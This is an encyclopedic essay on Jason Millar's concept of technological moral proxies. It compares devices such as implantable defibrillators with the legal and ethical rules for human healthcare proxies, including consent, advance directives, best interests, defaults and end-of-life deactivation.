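# Technological moral proxies: machines that make ethical decisions for their users, and the comparison with healthcare proxies

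## Healthcare proxies and the rules they follow

A technological moral proxy is a machine whose design or settings determine, on someone's behalf, the answer to a moral question that arises in use. The standard example is the implantable cardioverter-defibrillator (ICD), a device in the chest that detects dangerous heart rhythms and gives shocks to stop them. If a patient is dying of something else and the device is still on, it will keep giving shocks to restart her heart, and whether it should do so is a moral question as well as a technical one. A self-driving car raises a similar question when every available manoeuvre puts somebody's life at risk. The philosopher Jason Millar proposed in 2014 and 2015 that we judge such machines by the norms bioethics has developed for healthcare proxies.

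A healthcare proxy, or surrogate, is a person who makes medical decisions for a patient who cannot make them. The principal is the person for whom a proxy, human or machine, makes decisions. The rules for human proxies all start from the rule that patients who can decide for themselves do so.

### Informed consent

That rule is fairly recent in practice. Until the later twentieth century, doctors in North America commonly made deeply personal decisions for patients who were able to make their own. They told patients what the best course was, often lied to them on principle, and sometimes intervened against their stated wishes. Bioethicists call this paternalism, which means overriding or bypassing a person's choice for her own good in a matter that is hers to decide.

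Legal precedent had long supported the opposite view. In 1914 the New York judge Benjamin Cardozo wrote that every mentally sound adult has the right to decide "what should be done with his own body". He held that a surgeon who operates without consent commits an assault, except in an emergency when the patient is unconscious. In *Eichner v. Dillon* (1981), the New York Court of Appeals relied on that passage and noted that a doctor who treats a patient without consent is liable even if the treatment was needed to save the patient's life.

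Informed consent replaced paternalism as the standard. The patient must be capable of making the decision and must make it without pressure or coercion. She needs adequate information about risks and benefits and a reasonably full set of options, and she can change her mind later. A doctor may recommend an option, but the patient can accept or refuse it. Paternalism undermines most of these conditions. For example, a patient whose doctor has lied to her lacks information, and if he has mentioned only one treatment, she also lacks options.

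A proxy makes decisions when the patient lacks decision-making capacity, the ability to understand, weigh and communicate a particular decision at a particular time. Chaet (2019) distinguishes capacity from competence, a legal standard that covers all of a person's decisions at all times. A patient can therefore have capacity for one decision and lack it for another on the same day. Compassion in Dying's *Making decisions in someone's best interests* describes a person with advanced dementia who can decide what to eat that day but not whether to refuse CPR.

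In England and Wales, the *Mental Capacity Act 2005* divides the ability to make a decision into four parts: understanding the relevant information, retaining it (even briefly), using or weighing it, and communicating the decision by any means. Someone who cannot do one of these because of an impairment of the mind or brain lacks capacity in that matter. But doctors must start by presuming capacity, must take all practicable steps to help the patient decide, and may not infer incapacity merely from an unwise decision. Without the last rule, a doctor could return to paternalism by treating a patient's disagreement as evidence of incapacity.

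### How a proxy comes to have power

Incapacity is common among hospital patients. *From inferring preferences to enabling choice* (Funer and Hempeler, 2026) cites studies in which a quarter to a third of hospitalised adults lacked capacity when a key decision was due, and reviews that found an average of around 40 to 45 per cent among psychiatric inpatients. Even so, a proxy is a last resort, because medical decisions are among the most private a person makes and few people would give them up willingly. Under the American Medical Association's Code of Medical Ethics (*Decisions for Adult Patients Who Lack Capacity*), physicians should keep involving an impaired patient as far as she is able, even when she has named a surrogate. In England, decision-makers must also consider whether and when a patient is likely to regain capacity, which allows them to postpone a decision that can wait.

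A proxy's authority can come from the patient, a statute or a court. The patient may appoint someone while she has capacity, usually through a durable power of attorney for health care in the United States and through a lasting power of attorney in England. If she has appointed nobody, the law in many US states assigns a relative from a ranked list, typically with the spouse near the top. Courts can also appoint a guardian or make the decision themselves. State laws vary widely, and Farrell et al. (2016) called for a national effort to reduce the differences in how states treat "unbefriended" patients, who have no one to speak for them.

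England does not use a list of relatives. Unless there is an attorney or a deputy appointed by the Court of Protection, the decision falls to whoever is responsible for the care or treatment. According to Medical Protection's *Mental Capacity Act 2005* (2020), that is often the day-to-day carer or the treating doctor. This differs from the old paternalism because the doctor must consult the people who care for the patient, where practicable, and apply a statutory test. Judges should prefer making a single decision themselves to appointing a deputy, and should keep a deputy's powers as limited in scope and duration as they reasonably can.

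### Known wishes, substituted judgment, best interests

A healthcare proxy usually has three rules to apply in order. She should follow the patient's known wishes. If none apply, she should decide as the patient would have decided, and if nobody can work that out, she should choose what is best for the patient.

Suppose a stroke has left Ruth, a 78-year-old retired music teacher, unable to speak or understand speech, and her daughter is her healthcare proxy. Ruth now has pneumonia and will probably die within days without a ventilator. She would probably survive the infection on one, but her neurologists do not expect her language to return.

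Suppose Ruth wrote an advance directive two years ago, refusing a ventilator if brain damage had permanently taken away her ability to communicate. Her daughter now has very little to decide. An advance directive is instructions that a person gives, while capable, for treatment after they lose capacity. It may be oral or written, and according to the American Medical Association's *Advance Directives*, patients can also use one to name their proxy. Funer and Hempeler give two reasons why a directive comes first. It is direct evidence of what the patient wanted, while anything else is inference. It is also an act of self-determination, a point they take from the philosophers Allen Buchanan and Dan Brock. Ruth's directive is a choice she made, not just evidence of what she would have chosen.

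In English law, a valid advance decision to refuse treatment has the same effect as a refusal made at the time by a capable patient. If the treatment would sustain life, the advance decision must be written, signed and witnessed, and must state that it applies even if life is at risk. The advance decision no longer applies if circumstances arise that the patient did not foresee and that would have changed her mind.

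In some jurisdictions, spoken wishes can be enough. *Eichner* concerned Brother Joseph Fox, an 83-year-old member of a Catholic order who went into cardiac arrest during a hernia operation and was left in a vegetative state on a respirator. In 1976 his community had discussed Karen Ann Quinlan, a young woman in the same condition, and he had said he wanted none of this "extraordinary business" for himself. He said so again a couple of months before his final stay in hospital. The New York Court of Appeals required clear and convincing evidence, the highest standard in civil cases, and found that the testimony met it. The court did not decide whether anyone could have refused the respirator for him if he had never stated his wishes.

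Suppose instead that Ruth left no written instructions. She watched her husband spend his last weeks on a ventilator and called it the cruellest thing she had ever seen, but she also went through a second course of chemotherapy at 70 because she wanted to hear her granddaughter play in public. Under the standard of substituted judgment, her daughter must decide as Ruth would have decided if capable. The American Medical Association says the daughter should consider Ruth's views about how life should be lived, how she constructed her life story, and her attitudes to sickness, suffering and particular procedures. The list does not include what the daughter would want for herself or what she wants for her mother. Setting those wishes aside is difficult, and an outsider can hardly check whether she has done so. Relatives misjudge the patient's preference in around a third of hypothetical cases.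 The evidence about Ruth's wishes is mixed, so even a scrupulous daughter has to interpret it.

Finally, suppose that Ruth collapsed in a city where nobody knows her, and a court has appointed a guardian. The guardian has no evidence of what she would have wanted, so must decide according to her best interests. This means considering the pain the intervention would cause, the degree of benefit and the potential for it, any impairments that may result, and quality of life as the patient experiences it. For the same illness, the directive would rule out the ventilator and her daughter could reasonably decide either way, but the guardian would quite likely agree to it, at least for a trial period.

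English law does not follow this order. Apart from valid advance decisions, anything done for a person without capacity must be in her best interests. Parliament left that term undefined because, according to the official commentary on the *Mental Capacity Act 2005*, it has to cover so many kinds of decision. The decision-maker must consider Ruth's past and present wishes, and the beliefs and values that would have influenced her, but Mind's *Mental Capacity Act 2005* warns that other factors may outweigh a person's wishes in court. In principle, an English proxy who is confident of what Ruth would have chosen can therefore lawfully choose something else, whereas a surrogate following the American code should not. The gap may be narrower in practice. Refolo, Sacchini and colleagues (2025), in *Should Artificial Intelligence-Based Patient Preference Predictors Be Used for Incapacitated Patients?*,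 point out that ethicists often treat respect for someone's preferences as strong evidence of her well-being, or even as part of it, so preferences carry weight under both standards.

### Re S.D.

The Supreme Court of British Columbia mixed the two standards in *Re S.D.*, decided in March 1983. S.D. was Stephen Dawson, a severely disabled boy who was almost seven. Meningitis shortly after birth had caused profound brain damage, and at five months he was given a shunt, a plastic tube that drained excess fluid from his head. In February 1983 the shunt stopped working. His parents agreed to an operation to repair it, but withdrew their consent after thinking about it for a day. They believed he was in pain and should be allowed to die with dignity. The province's child-protection authority took him into care, but a lower court returned him to his parents, ruling that the operation was an extraordinary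 intervention and not necessary medical attention. Four days later Justice McKenzie of the Supreme Court ordered the surgery.

A copy of McKenzie's reasons is in the Ronald Reagan Presidential Library's *American Life Lobby (4 of 4)*, and most of it is evidence about what Stephen's life was like. His parents said he suffered and could not communicate. Hospital staff who worked with him said he smiled when people touched him, giggled when they copied his sounds, and had learned in a few months to keep his hands out of his mouth for up to half an hour when asked. His teacher had never seen him cry. It was also not certain that he would die without the operation. One specialist thought he might live for months or years, with further brain damage and in pain. McKenzie began from a presumption in favour of life and could not accept that Stephen would be better off dead. Etmanski, who campaigned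 on the winning side and stayed in touch with Stephen, reports in *Stephen Dawson* that many years later he was living in a community outside Vancouver and was an avid fan of country music.

The result looks right on that evidence, but the test is odder. McKenzie wrote that the central concern was Stephen's best interest, but he took his test from *Weberlist*, a New York decision in which the judge had asked what the court's ward "would choose, if he were in a position to make a sound judgment". That is a test of substituted judgment, and Stephen had never been in a position to make a sound judgment about anything. McKenzie tried to solve this by considering life from Stephen's point of view, reasoning that a boy who has never known life without disability would not measure his own against a healthy child's. This is a useful guard against prejudice, since it stops a healthy adult from asking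 whether he himself would want to live like that, but it cannot reveal what Stephen would choose. To answer that, we would have to imagine a Stephen who could weigh life against death but had only the experience of the boy who could not. The order still has good support without this imaginary Stephen, because the smiles, the learning and the pain of a blocked shunt are all evidence about the boy's best interests.

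Other judges have refused to combine the standards. The New York Court of Appeals decided John Storar's case alongside Brother Fox's. Storar was 52, with a mental age of about 18 months, and had terminal bladder cancer. His mother wanted to stop his blood transfusions because he disliked them, and the lower courts accepted her as the best judge of what he would want. The Court of Appeals reversed their decision. An expert witness had compared asking what Storar would want if he were competent to asking "if it snowed all summer would it then be winter?", and the judges agreed that the question was unrealistic. They applied the rule for infants, whose parents may not refuse lifesaving treatment for them.

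In *E. (Mrs.) v. Eve* (1986) the Supreme Court of Canada took the same view of a mother's request to have her intellectually disabled adult daughter sterilised. The judges reasoned that when a court makes the choice, it is "obviously fiction" to call it the patient's. The American Medical Association's order of standards likewise has surrogates apply the best-interests standard directly when the patient never had capacity.

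### Limits on a proxy

A proxy has far less freedom than a capable patient, who may choose foolishly or for no reason at all. The limits below come mainly from the *Mental Capacity Act 2005* (text current to April 2026), and some come from the American code and the Canadian courts.

1. The power exists only while the patient cannot make the decision in question. A deputy with reasonable grounds to believe that she can must leave it to her, and she may revoke a lasting power of attorney at any time when she has the capacity to do so.

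2. The power has a fixed scope. An attorney must keep to the conditions in the document, may refuse life-sustaining treatment only if the document expressly provides for it, and cannot appoint her own successor. A deputy may not refuse life-sustaining treatment at all. Some choices, including consent to marriage and to sexual relations, are closed to every proxy.

3. A proxy must encourage the patient to take part as fully as possible, and must consider whether something less restrictive would serve the purpose as well. She may restrain the patient only to prevent harm to her, and only in proportion to that harm.

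4. Conflicts of interest count against the proxy. In *Eve* the Supreme Court of Canada sympathised with the mother, who would probably have had to bring up any grandchild, but held that the court's power exists for people who cannot help themselves and not to relieve their carers. American physicians should consult an ethics committee or similar body if they judge that a decision primarily serves the surrogate or a third party.

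5. Other people can review the decision. The physician is usually the first to do so, and should also seek outside help when a surrogate's choice is clearly not what the patient would have decided, or could not reasonably be in her best interests. In England the Court of Protection can give an attorney directions and require reports, accounts and records. Doctors may keep the patient alive while the court considers the matter.

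6. A court can remove the proxy. It may dismiss a deputy, or revoke an attorney's power if the patient can no longer do so herself, when the proxy has exceeded her authority or acted against the patient's best interests. It need not wait for the harm, because a proposal to act in that way is sufficient ground.

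## How a device comes to make a moral decision

People often describe technology as morally neutral. On this view a tool contributes nothing to right and wrong, and only its designers and users deserve praise or blame. The best-known version is the slogan that guns don't kill people, people do. Millar (2015), in *Technology as Moral Proxy*, rejects neutrality, and his argument for treating some devices like healthcare proxies has roughly five steps:

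1. Artefacts are not morally neutral, because their design or settings can answer a moral question that arises while somebody is using them.
2. A device that answers such a question acts as a moral proxy for a person, namely whoever set it to work that way.
3. Bioethics has established norms for proxies.
4. Those norms should also apply to devices that act as proxies.
5. In medicine, a capable patient decides about her own life and death. A device that settles such a question should therefore act for its user, in the way she has chosen.

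Bioethics clearly has norms for proxies, even if English law and the American code give different weight to the patient's wishes. The other steps need more defence.

### Delegating tasks to things

The case against neutrality comes from science and technology studies, a field that examines how technology and society shape each other. In *Where Are the Missing Masses?*, the French sociologist Latour (1992) describes trying to start his car without fastening his seat belt. A light flashed and an alarm sounded until he gave in after twenty seconds. He then imagines engineers linking the ignition to a sensor in the belt. If he had a mechanic disconnect the sensor, they could design a belt that straps the driver in whenever the door closes, and he could no longer break the law. He asks whether the morality would be in him or in the car, and answers that he, the car, the engineers and the police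 together make him behave.

Latour uses the word "delegation" for handing a task to a thing. He suggests working out what a thing does by imagining what people would have to do without it. Without hinges, anyone entering a building would have to knock a hole in the wall and then rebuild it. Hinges do not keep a door shut, though, so the owners must either hire a porter or fit an automatic door-closer. A porter needs daily supervision and may fail after two reliable months, while most of the work on a door-closer ends once it is installed. But if the spring is too strong, visitors have to hurry through or the door hits them in the face. Latour concludes that people delegate "values, duties, and ethics" to things as well as physical force.

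*Materializing Morality* (Verbeek, 2006) applies this to the ethics of design. A speed bump makes drivers slow down to protect their shock absorbers, without relying on a message as a road sign does. Verbeek's medical example is ultrasound, which makes it easy to measure the thickness of a fetus's neck, an indicator of the risk of Down's syndrome. Once parents have the scan, they see the pregnancy partly in terms of disease and whether to prevent the birth. Verbeek concludes that technologies give "material answers" to the question of how to act, and that engineers are therefore doing ethics, usually without intending to.

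A defender of neutrality could accept all these examples and still attribute the morality to the engineers who designed the belt and the council that laid the speed bump. Some philosophers defend this position and hold that artefacts have at most instrumental value. Brey (2014), in *From Moral Agents to Moral Factors*, takes the middle view that artefacts play moral roles without being moral agents. This view is enough for Millar's argument. Suppose two dying patients both want no resuscitation, but one has a working defibrillator and the other's is off. Only the first will get shocks, and the patients' wishes alone cannot explain the difference.

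### Jane's defibrillator

Millar's main example is Jane, a fictional patient based on first-person accounts of living with an ICD. About ten years ago, an ambulance took Jane to hospital with a heart attack, and she learned that she has a heart condition that can cause life-threatening rhythms without warning. She was otherwise healthy. Her cardiologist recommended an ICD, and she agreed to the operation.

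Three uneventful years later, she felt lightheaded in a meeting, and then felt a jolt she compares to a horse kicking her in the chest. Several more followed. Her colleagues called an ambulance, and the paramedics found her conscious but in shock. At the hospital she learned that the ICD had delivered seven series of shocks. Her doctors told her it had worked perfectly and saved her life.

Latour's rule shows that the ICD replaced several people and a good deal of luck. Without the implant, Jane would have needed to be near other people when her heart failed, and one of them would have had to call for help. The paramedics would have had to arrive in time and work out what was wrong, possibly without knowing about her condition, and then use their own defibrillator.

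The ICD also replaces paramedics' judgement about whether to resuscitate Jane at all. At work, that hardly mattered, because Jane wanted to live and any paramedic would have tried to save her. But suppose she is now dying of another illness and has a do-not-resuscitate order, which tells staff not to restart her heart. Staff can comply by doing nothing, but an active ICD will still give shocks until somebody turns it off. Millar says there is no objective answer to whether it should stay on. Like Ruth's ventilator, it could give one patient time she values and prolong the death of another.

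Millar distinguishes between delegating a decision and delegating an intervention. Designers delegate the decision through a setting, in this case a switch that makes the ICD active or inactive. Delegating the intervention requires more complex equipment, including a power source, an algorithm that recognises dangerous rhythms, and leads that carry the current to the heart. Other medical arrangements delegate only one of these. A paramedic's defibrillator delivers the shock, but the crew decides whether to use it. A do-not-resuscitate order records a decision and leaves people to carry it out. An ICD delegates both, so nobody else needs to be involved at the moment of crisis.

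The two levels also work on different timescales. The algorithm checks Jane's heartbeat continuously and can respond to a change within seconds, while the switch stays in the same position until someone changes it, whatever happens to her. In this respect, the ICD differs from a human proxy as Latour's door-closer differs from his porter. A human proxy who learned that Jane had a terminal illness could reconsider whether resuscitation still made sense. The ICD monitors her heart rhythm and has no information about her prognosis, so the moral decision set by the switch can become outdated while the device works perfectly.

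An ICD also does not check whether Jane has decision-making capacity. A healthcare proxy has no power while the patient can decide for herself, but Jane was conscious when the paramedics reached her and may have been conscious through most of the shocks. In practice, nobody could have asked her between shocks. Her agreement to the implant was more like an advance directive than the appointment of a proxy, because she could only decide beforehand.

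### Whom the device acts for

According to Millar, a device acts on behalf of whoever chose its operating mode. If Jane has chosen to have her ICD turned off, it acts for her. If a carmaker has fixed how its cars behave in an unavoidable crash, the car acts for the carmaker.

The person who gives a healthcare proxy power is often the person the proxy serves, but not always. When a judge appoints a guardian for Ruth, the guardian acts for Ruth, not for the judge. Millar addresses part of this difficulty in *Proxy Prudence*, a conference paper on responsibility, by asking first on whose behalf a robot was acting and then on whose behalf it ought to have been acting. On this reading, "whoever set the device" answers only the first question. A device that acts for the wrong person is still a proxy, but an illegitimate one.

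The factual question can be hard to answer too. Medical Xpress (2014) reported a study in which only 15 per cent of ICD patients had thought about turning the device off if they became terminally ill, and 3 per cent had discussed managing it with their clinicians. Just over half had advance directives, but only one patient's directive mentioned the device. Relias Media's *Who decides when to turn off lifesaving devices?* describes an older study of 100 terminally ill patients at Yale-New Haven Hospital in Connecticut. Doctors had discussed deactivation in 27 cases, and in fewer than 45 per cent of the cases with do-not-resuscitate orders. Many of the people the researchers spoke to did not know that an ICD could be turned off.

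So for many of these patients, nobody had decided that the device should keep restarting a dying person's heart. A cardiologist had activated it years earlier to protect someone who expected to live. Millar's rule would make the ICD a proxy for that cardiologist, or for the patient who agreed to the operation, but neither may have considered whether it should stay on when the patient was dying. The rule works much better when someone has chosen a setting with the moral question in mind.

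### Which devices are proxies

*Technology as moral proxy* (Millar, 2014) classifies a technology as a moral proxy if it provides a material answer to a moral question that arises in the context of use. A device is therefore not a moral proxy just because it has a setting.

A thermostat in a family's living room usually fails the test, because choosing between 19 and 21 degrees is a question of comfort and cost. But suppose a landlord locks the thermostat in a frail tenant's flat at 14 degrees to save money. How cold he may let her get is a moral question, and the locked thermostat settles it for him. The same device can pass or fail, so the test has to apply to a use rather than a type of product. Verbeek similarly observes that the telephone and the typewriter began as aids for people with impaired hearing or sight and became something else in use. Designers therefore cannot always tell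 in advance whether they are building a proxy.

Seat belts show the difference between a device that influences a decision and one that makes it. Latour's alarm pressured him to buckle up but left the decision with him, and he resisted for twenty seconds. A lock that keeps the engine from starting until the belt is fastened takes the decision away from the driver, unless a mechanic disables it. If we accept that whether to obey the law and protect oneself is a moral question, the lock passes Millar's test. But unlike a healthcare proxy, who steps in when a patient cannot decide, the lock overrules a driver who is able to. Its closest medical parallel is the paternalistic doctor. Millar could welcome this result, since he wants to help engineers notice paternalism, but it means that a device can pass his test without representing its user in any way.

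The ICD passes Millar's test more easily, because the position of its switch determines whether it will try to restart a dying patient's heart. Ultrasound fails, even though it is one of Verbeek's best examples. A scan raises a moral question and influences how parents think about it, but the parents still have to answer it. Millar's test therefore covers fewer devices than Verbeek's account of moral influence.

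### Two objections

One objection is that an ICD cannot be a proxy because it does not decide anything; it only detects a rhythm and delivers a current. Millar replies that an ideal human proxy makes no decision either, but acts "merely as a conduit" for the patient's wishes. Human proxies fail when bias, emotion or poor reasoning leads them to add something of their own. A well-designed ICD has none of these weaknesses, so it might come closer to the ideal than a relative does.

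Millar's reply is convincing when the patient has a clear wish. If Jane wants the ICD off and someone turns it off, the device will carry out her wish more reliably than an anxious husband might. But Millar derives the conduit ideal from the test in *Re S.D.*, and Stephen Dawson had no wish about surgery to convey. A conduit would also have no wish to convey when Ruth is alone in a strange city. Somebody has to decide in such cases, and if a machine does, Millar's reply no longer applies. People also dispute whether human proxies should aim to be conduits even when the patient's wishes are known.

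The other objection is that calling a device a proxy treats an object as an agent. Millar answers that he makes no claim about the inner life of artefacts. Elsewhere he has placed sophisticated machines between objects and agents, but he thinks his design framework does not depend on that view. Designers need only treat the device as if it were a proxy, provided that this helps them see how it affects users morally.

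### What the as-if reply gives up

Human proxies are moral agents: they can act rightly or wrongly and be held responsible for what they do. In 2004 the philosophers Luciano Floridi and J. W. Sanders set out conditions under which artificial agents could also be moral agents. Deborah Johnson argued in *Computer systems* (2006) that computer systems are moral entities but not, on their own, moral agents, and that the designer, the artefact and the user all need moral evaluation. In *Un-making artificial moral agents* (2008), Johnson and Miller disputed Floridi and Sanders's position, arguing that we should not detach computer systems from the people who design them and the social conditions in which people make and use them.

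Grodzinsky, Miller and Wolf (2008), in *The ethics of designing artificial agents*, distinguish programs that can modify themselves from programs that cannot. They hold that an agent with a fixed program is not a moral agent and that its designer is fully responsible for its behaviour. They argue that the designer of an agent that can learn still has strong moral responsibility. On this account, the designer of an ICD that follows fixed rules is clearly responsible for what it does.

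The as-if reply lets Millar stay out of this dispute. It also avoids a problem that Nyholm (2017) identifies in the literature on self-driving cars and autonomous weapons, where ethicists attribute independent agency to machines and then worry that nobody is responsible for the harm the machines cause. But the reply also has drawbacks.

Many of the rules for healthcare proxies require a person to encourage the patient to take part, find out what she values and set aside the proxy's own wishes. An ICD cannot consult Jane, so these rules can have an effect only if they apply to the people around the device. Johnson and Powers, in *Computers as Surrogate Agents*, find a similar gap when they compare computer programs with lawyers and stockbrokers. A human agent often has a duty to gather and update the information she needs, and her client can sue her if she is careless. The quality of a computer's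 information depends on the program and its user. In Jane's case, someone at her clinic would have to be responsible for noticing that she is now dying and asking about the switch.

The reply also weakens the argument for applying human norms to devices. If an ICD only resembles a proxy, the norms for proxies do not apply to it automatically, and each one needs its own justification. The central norm is easy to justify, since Jane should decide whether the shocks continue because it is her life. But that reason does not depend on comparing the device to a proxy. It comes from informed consent, which governs patients who can decide, and not from the rules for patients who cannot. The comparison helps engineers notice that a technical setting involves a moral decision, but it is less helpful in showing who should make that decision.

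A more radical challenge is that some moral decisions require a moral agent. In *On Artificial Moral Agency*, Semler (2025) argues that existing AI systems, specifically large language models and reinforcement learning systems, have no mental states and so cannot act intentionally. She concludes that it is wrong to delegate moral decisions to them, even when their outputs are reliable and accurate, because this replaces what should have been a moral action with mere behaviour. Treating the system as if it were a proxy does not answer this objection, because its outputs would still only be treated as if they were actions.

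Semler's argument does not seem to count against an ICD that Jane has chosen to turn off, because she has made the moral decision herself and the device only carries it out. The argument is stronger against a system that infers what an unconscious patient would want and acts on that inference. The as-if reply is therefore easiest to defend for simple devices whose settings the user chose deliberately, and it needs more support as machines do more of the reasoning.

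### From conference paper to dissertation

Millar developed the idea over about eighteen months. In April 2014 he presented *Proxy Prudence* at the University of Miami, offering the idea as a way to think about responsibility for robots beyond asking who caused the harm. In May he gave *Technology as moral proxy* in Chicago, at the first ethics symposium of the IEEE, a professional body for engineers. This talk focused more on paternalism and user autonomy. The magazine article appeared in June 2015, in an issue that guest editors Miller and Herkert introduced in *Special Issue on Ethics 2014/ISTAS 2014* (2015). Millar admitted in the article that he had laid only the theoretical groundwork and had not yet explained how engineers should apply the idea.

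Millar tried to fill that gap in his doctoral dissertation, *Technological Moral Proxies and the Ethical Limits of Automating Decision-Making* (Queen's University, Ontario, October 2015). In it he calls the technological moral proxy a "useful metaphor" for importing norms from bioethics, which is more modest than the 2014 claim that we can and should characterise some technologies as moral proxies. He adds a rudimentary taxonomy of delegation, to separate ethically permissible automated decisions from impermissible ones, and a practical tool for designers and regulators. In his later *An Ethics Evaluation Tool for Automating Ethical Decision-Making*, he says that hard moral cases require input from the user. This suggests that designers may settle some easier questions themselves, so they need a way to tell which cases are hard.

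## Consent, defaults and control over the settings

A cardiologist can choose most of an ICD's many settings without asking the patient. Jane probably has no view about how many fast heartbeats the device should count before it acts, but she may well have one about whether it should restart her heart when she is dying. Millar's taxonomy of delegation is meant to separate these two kinds of decision. His 2016 paper, *An Ethics Evaluation Tool for Automating Ethical Decision-Making in Robots*, gives two conditions under which leaving the user out of a decision threatens her autonomy: the decision has direct and significant moral implications for her, and the established norms of the context call for her input.

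Hospitals already make a similar distinction. Once a patient in intensive care has agreed to a course of treatment, the nurse can choose and give drugs within it without asking again. If the course of treatment changes, staff must ask the patient or her proxy. Millar treats the nurse's choices as acceptable paternalism. He calls the decisions that need the user's input "hard moral cases". Here he follows the philosopher Ruth Chang, who considers a choice hard when each option is better in some respects and neither is better overall.

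In medicine, though, the norms of consent matter more than how hard the case is. A capable patient may refuse an antibiotic that would almost certainly cure her, and her doctor is not allowed to give it to her anyway just because the right answer seems obvious.

### What consent requires of a device

To give informed consent to an ICD, a patient needs to know that it could save her life, that it may shock her while she is dying of something else, and that a clinician can turn the shocks off without pain or surgery. Few patients seem to know this at the start. *Shifting paradigms in ICD tachytherapy deactivation in the final phase of life* (al Jaff, Egorova and colleagues, 2026) cites a European survey in which only 25 per cent of patients knew at implantation that deactivation was possible in the last phase of life. Ross (2023), in *End-of-Life Discussions With Cardiac Implantable Electronic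 Device Patients and Family Members*, found no mention of deactivation in the ICD material for patients on the American Heart Association's website.

Some clinicians deliberately avoid mentioning deactivation when they offer a patient an implantable cardioverter defibrillator (ICD). For *‘You can’t start a car when there’s no petrol left’* (2021), Standing, Thomson and colleagues observed 38 hospital consultations in England and interviewed 80 patients, bereaved relatives and clinicians between 2013 and 2015. Some of the clinicians thought it confusing to talk about dying while offering a device that prevents death, and others doubted that patients would remember the conversation. These worries are reasonable, but one patient said he might have thought about refusing the ICD if anyone had mentioned deactivation. Telling him later could not fully make up for the omission, because he had already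 accepted the device.

Consent also requires real options. An ICD that nobody could turn off would leave the patient with no options after the operation, so Millar considers the switch an ethical requirement. A single switch may still offer too few options, because many ICDs also work as pacemakers, and a patient may want to give up the shocks but keep the pacing that prevents breathlessness or fainting.

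The choice must also be free of pressure. Fred, a patient interviewed by Standing and colleagues, had declined to join the waiting list for a heart transplant and wanted his ICD turned off. He said his cardiologist told him he would drop dead as soon as it was turned off. This was false, because turning off the shocks does not stop the heart and only means that the device will not intervene if a dangerous rhythm occurs later. Fred and his wife took the remark as an attempt to change his mind.

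A patient can withdraw consent at any time. Burton, Clayville and colleagues observe in *The Heart of the Matter* that this makes consent deliberately inefficient, since doctors must make sure that each patient understands, and the consent process is never quite finished. Engineers usually aim for efficiency. Burton and colleagues give the example of a manufacturer that sends a software update to every implant at once, assuming that patients agreed to updates when they agreed to the device. A patient whose condition or wishes have changed may not want hers updated. For the same reason, an off setting on Jane's ICD is not enough if using it takes several appointments that she is too ill to attend.

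### Defaults

Millar wants engineers to design devices so that users must explicitly activate any mode that settles a moral question. Otherwise a user may hand over moral authority without realising it, and the device may follow a preset she would have changed.

Taken literally, this would be dangerous for ICD patients, because a patient who had not yet activated the device could die of the arrhythmia it was implanted to stop. The device has to be either on or off after surgery, so some default is unavoidable. Defaults are also powerful. *Smart Defaults*, a working paper on consumer choice, gives three reasons: people read a default as a recommendation, they are subject to cognitive biases, and changing a setting takes effort.

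Too many explicit choices would also burden patients. Someone facing heart surgery already has a lot to take in, and if her doctors asked her about every setting, she might stop listening before they reached the one that mattered. Patients may also have no settled view yet. A healthy 50-year-old who has to say what she would want in the last week of a terminal illness may guess, and the device would store her guess as a considered wish.

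A better approach is to let consent to the implant activate the device, but treat that consent as provisional. Professional guidance in the United States already takes a similar approach. Ross recommends discussing deactivation before implantation, each time a surgeon replaces the generator (the unit that contains the battery), after any significant change in health, and during end-of-life planning. If the patient is in crisis, the conversation can wait. People interviewed by Standing and colleagues suggested further prompts, such as a hospital admission, a shock, or the signing of a do-not-resuscitate form.

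Engineers could build some of these prompts into clinic software. A prompt should raise the question without changing the setting, because an ICD that turns itself off when nobody renews the setting could kill a patient who wants to live, while one that stays on too long can cause pain and prolong dying.

### Gatekeepers and patient safety

In Millar's 2016 version of Jane's story, she has terminal pancreatic cancer and has asked not to be resuscitated and to have her ICD turned off. Her healthcare team agrees not to perform CPR, but the physician who oversees the device refuses to deactivate it because he regards deactivation as a kind of assisted suicide.

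Professional bodies reject this view. Ross writes that the Heart Rhythm Society and its partner organisations held in 2010 that deactivation at the end of life is ethical, even though some clinicians may be personally uncomfortable with it. A recent review, *Multidisciplinary Approach to Ventricular Arrhythmias in the CICU*, reports that current guidelines distinguish it ethically and legally from assisted suicide and euthanasia, and classify it as withdrawing a treatment that has become burdensome and futile. If Jane's physician cannot accept this, he can decline to do it himself and ask a colleague, but his objection does not justify letting the shocks continue.

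Millar is suspicious of gatekeepers in general, not just in this case. If Jane told her husband that she no longer wanted resuscitation, she would not need a cardiologist's permission. Millar thinks a gatekeeper between a patient and her device could be just as objectionable as one between a patient and her human proxy.

The obvious objection to letting a patient turn off her own ICD is safety. She might do it by accident, in a moment of despair, during delirium, or without understanding what the setting does, or someone else might do it to her. Millar accepts that designers must guard against accidents, and that Jane's lack of direct control might have resulted from careful discussion among clinicians, lawyers, ethicists and patients. But he argues that stopping a competent person from doing what she deliberately intends is different from preventing accidents. The belief that patients need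 an expert to protect them from their own judgement helped sustain the old paternalism.

His distinction is right, but a switch cannot detect it. A confirmation screen will catch most accidental presses, but a delirious patient can still confirm her choice. Telling her apart from a competent patient takes an assessment of decision-making capacity, which healthcare norms also require. A clinician acting as gatekeeper can reasonably make sure that Jane understands the setting and check her capacity if there is real reason to doubt it, but he may not refuse because he disagrees with her. By this standard, Jane's physician and Fred's cardiologist both overstepped, although the requirement to speak to a clinician was not itself the problem.

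Many patients never reach the point of refusal. Standing and colleagues found that no group of clinicians took primary responsibility for discussing deactivation. Cardiologists may rarely see a patient after the implant. The physiologists who check the devices see patients regularly, but some felt they lacked the training to talk about death. Heart failure nurses said they were already having these conversations. In one family, a nurse had discussed the patient's wishes with him in advance, but the cardiologist questioned his preference for deactivation and asked his wife whether he was ready. She said no, and the device stayed on until hours before he died.

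### What happens to dying patients

In the most recent large study, from Leiden in the Netherlands, al Jaff and colleagues reviewed the records of 1,606 ICD patients who had died between 2006 and 2022. Clinicians had turned off treatment for dangerous heart rhythms before death in 42 per cent of them. The share rose from 7 per cent in 2006 to 59 per cent in 2022, growing by about five percentage points a year until 2014 and then barely changing. European guidance was published in 2010 and Dutch guidance in 2013, while the share was rising fastest.

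The 42 per cent deactivation rate makes practice look somewhat worse than it was, since nobody can turn off a device in anticipation of a sudden death. Without the sudden deaths and those of unknown cause, the rate rises to about half. Some of the remaining patients whose ICDs stayed on may also have wanted to keep them on. One patient in the English study, Burt, said he would miss his if someone took it away. A deactivation rate therefore does not measure how often the setting matched the patient's wishes.

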